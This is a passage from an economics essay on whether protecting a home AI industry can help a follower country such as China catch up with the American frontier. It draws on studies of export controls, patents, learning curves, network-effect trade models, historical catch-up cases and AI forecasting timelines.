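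This classification is very crude. Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they counted forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, DeepSeek also released a major model, which would have attracted programmers anyway. The result shows that interest in language models rose around these events, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused the rise.

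Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving compute, relative to American researchers, after the 2022 controls. But they measured the difference in the number of papers, which would also grow if Chinese researchers were publishing more on every AI topic. The study's descriptive findings are more convincing. Chinese open-weight models multiplied after 2022, and researchers in both countries use them at similar rates. China was already promoting open-source software before the controls, though the controls may have strengthened this policy.

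Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, studied 6.7 million patents that inventors in China had filed there. They translated the titles and abstracts into English, picked out scientific phrases and searched for the same phrases in earlier papers from around the world. Papers produced in China accounted for 1 per cent of the matches in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. The Chinese share is now larger in AI and some other fields, but the American share is still slightly larger in high-performance computing.

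They also looked for the country that had first published each phrase.

| Phrases in Chinese patents, 2025 | First published in the United States | First published in China |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years old | 41% | 3% |
| Newer | 12% | 46% |

Chinese inventors still rely heavily on old American ideas, but these are public, and no government can withdraw them. Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting access to American science is losing its effect.

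This conclusion is reasonable for published science, although the method probably exaggerates the change. As Chinese scientists publish more, any phrase becomes more likely to appear in a Chinese paper, whether or not the inventor learned it there. The study also measures only codified knowledge. Leading AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, so patents and papers don't reliably show how much Chinese companies depend on American models, chips or experience.

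### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models seem to be only months behind the best American ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap had stayed roughly constant on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Larger models are usually better and many of the leading open models are Chinese, so China's best were probably less than a year behind. In September 2026, according to Ruberry, Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had a preview of Mythos by June at the latest, which suggests that the lag in this one skill was only a few months.

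Tests may understate how far behind Chinese models are, because distilled models can do well on familiar benchmarks without being as good in general. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

### What a protected home market could build

AI companies learn from experience, but much of what they learn soon spreads to other countries, which weakens the infant-industry case for protecting them. Chinese companies also face little competition from American models at home, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China. As with chips, American decisions have given them much of the protection that a Chinese ban would. Protection would do more harm in countries that now use American models, because their businesses would have to switch to worse ones.

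User data might give established companies a lasting advantage because it shows which answers people reject, but large Chinese companies already have plenty of it. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video data are at least as good as Apple's or Google's. The article predicts that losing distillation would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than these large ones.

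Another possible advantage is a network effect, which makes a product more valuable as more people use it. Programmers write tools for popular open-weight models and publish modified versions. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these versions often matched or beat the developer's release on tests. This is partly because there are so many versions, and the best of 200 will tend to score well even if most are no better than the original.

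Network effects have not stopped users from switching models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, use of a new Tencent model rose by 379 per cent in one week in September 2026, making it the most popular model there. OpenRouter probably attracts people who like to compare models, so other customers may be more loyal. Companies that have built a model into their daily work would find it harder to switch.

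Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, analyse what protection does when network effects are strong. In their model, a home firm and a foreign firm sell to buyers in the home country. The price that firm i can charge is

p(i) = a + r(i) − (1 − b)q(i) − m q(j)

where q(i) is its own sales, q(j) is its rival's, a is basic demand and r(i) is extra quality from research. The network effect is b. If b is 0.5, selling one more unit lowers the price only half as much as it would without a network effect. The term m measures how easily buyers can replace one product with the other, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. It is negative if the products work better together.

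Both governments subsidise their own firm's research, and the home government can tax the foreign firm's sales. Subsidies can help because buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to other users, and so buy too little. If the products are unrelated, the home government should pay 1 / (1 + 2(1 − b)) of its firm's research costs, where b is the strength of the network effect. This share is a third without a network effect and half when b is 0.5.

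Hashimzade and Sun then simulated policy competition for different values of b and m. The home country always gained. Both countries gained when network effects were strong and the products either barely competed or complemented each other. When the products were moderate substitutes (m = 0.25), the foreign country always lost, and the two countries together gained only if the network effect was close to the strongest the model allows.

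AI models are often close substitutes, so the economic model implies that protection would mainly take profits from foreign companies. Some governments might be content with that. But the simulations give both firms the same starting costs and cover only one period, so neither firm starts behind and a protected firm can't learn over time. The simulations support subsidising research on products with network effects, but can't show whether protection would help a follower catch up.

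### Chasing a moving frontier

The worked example at the start assumed that the import price stayed at 60. If the leader's cost falls by a share g each year, and the follower's cost falls by a share λ each time its cumulative output doubles, the follower needs

n = ln(1 − g) / ln(1 − λ)

doublings a year just to keep pace. If g is 30 per cent and λ is 20 per cent, n is 1.6, so the follower's cumulative output has to triple every year.

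A fall of 30 per cent a year is realistic for AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a common type of calculation doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices doubled about every five years. This implies that the price of a given amount of calculation fell by about 29 per cent a year.

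| Year | Import price | Home cost, one unit a year | Home cost, cumulative output tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 42 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 70.2 | 49 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 64 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 59.6 | 24 |

A follower with steady output starts with costs 1.7 times the leader's and ends with costs more than four times the leader's. If it triples its cumulative output every year, it only keeps that ratio from rising. To match the leader's costs within five years, it would have to increase its cumulative output more than 1,200-fold, which few protected home markets could absorb.

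The cost of using AI is falling much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found falls ranging from 3-fold to 24-fold on two mathematics tests. If costs fell 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, a 13-fold fall every year would require 11.5 doublings a year, or a 2,900-fold rise in cumulative output.

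No follower could achieve that through its own production, but it doesn't have to, because much of the fall comes from better methods and better chips, and followers can use many of the methods too. An answer that costs 30 cents today would cost about 2.3 cents in a year and less than 0.2 cents in two. These figures are for running a model, not developing one, but a country that downloads an open-weight model also avoids most of the development cost, so it can match last year's best model cheaply.

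The frontier is hard to reach because it keeps moving. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. If compute were all that mattered, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 1.4 years behind (ln 10 / ln 5). Chinese companies seem to be closer than that despite a similar shortage, so better methods and learning from others have probably made up some of the difference. But a follower whose compute grows less than fivefold a year would keep falling further behind unless it also became more efficient.

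This makes a national model a very different investment from a cotton mill. French mills kept spinning for decades after the blockade, but a model that is merely competitive today may be worth little once a free one matches it. A government that wants a company at the frontier has to spend more each year, which makes Bastable's test hard to pass. If it only wants its businesses to have good AI, it can adapt an open-weight model for far less.

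### Decades of catch-up, years of AI progress

Most earlier catch-ups took decades.

| Case | Start | Later position | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton | Napoleon's blockade, 1806 | Still 25% dearer than British, late 1850s | about 50 |
| Meiji Japan | Opening to trade, 1858 | Faster export growth where there was most to learn, 1895 | 37 |
| American tinplate | McKinley tariff, 1890 | Cheaper than British, about 1910 | 20 |
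| Japanese memory chips | Joint research, 1976 | Most of the American market, 1986 | 10 |
| Chinese cars | First joint venture, 1983 | Nearly as few defects as joint-venture cars, 2014 | 31 |

Some AI forecasts are much shorter than any of these. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If this forecast is right, a new chip industry that needs ten years of support will come too late to affect the outcome. Chinese AI companies are in a better position because they are already close to the frontier, but they depend on chips, and catching up in chips is slow.

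### Would AI that improves AI make a lead permanent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. A company with more chips can run more of these systems as researchers. Epoch AI agrees that this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

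AI research shows signs of speeding up. In November 2026 the evaluator METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The calculation covers only one company and doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

When AI progresses faster, the same time lag leaves a follower further behind in capability. Leading models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a follower nine months behind is about 10 points behind. If progress became four times as fast and the follower stayed nine months behind, the gap would be about 42 points.

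Whether such a gap keeps growing depends on how hard further improvements are to find. A simple model is

dA/dt = cA^φ

where A is the ability of a company's AI, c is a constant that reflects its resources and φ measures how much better AI speeds up further progress. Suppose a follower travels the same path as the leader, a year later. If φ is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, and the leader's proportional advantage shrinks. If φ is exactly 1, the advantage stays the same. If φ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating and the leader pulls away. Nobody has measured φ well enough to settle the question.

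Even rapid acceleration would not make a lead permanent by itself. Progress would eventually reach physical limits, and a follower that could still get chips would reach the same limits later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the follower, for example through military superiority or control of the chip supply. People who expect a permanent lead are therefore predicting what governments or companies would do with a temporary one, as well as how the technology would develop.

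Others expect slower change. In 2025, Jensen Huang described the competition with China as a long race without an end. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This is a good argument about hospitals, banks and factories, but a weaker one about AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly and could speed up research long before most businesses change how they work.

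If a lead of a year or two could be decisive, the United States has strong reasons to restrict China's use of chips, rented compute and distillation now, even if it loses future sales. It also has a reason to keep its most capable models private, since rivals need access to a model to distil it. If change is gradual, China has time to replace whatever it can't buy, so selling chips and publishing open-weight models look more attractive.

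The infant-industry argument is weaker for a follower if timelines are short. In the worked example, the country recovered its spending only in the fifteenth year. If the next three years decide who leads, later savings hardly matter, and a country without its own frontier companies would do better to secure access to foreign models and compute. With longer timelines, it has years to train engineers and build suppliers.
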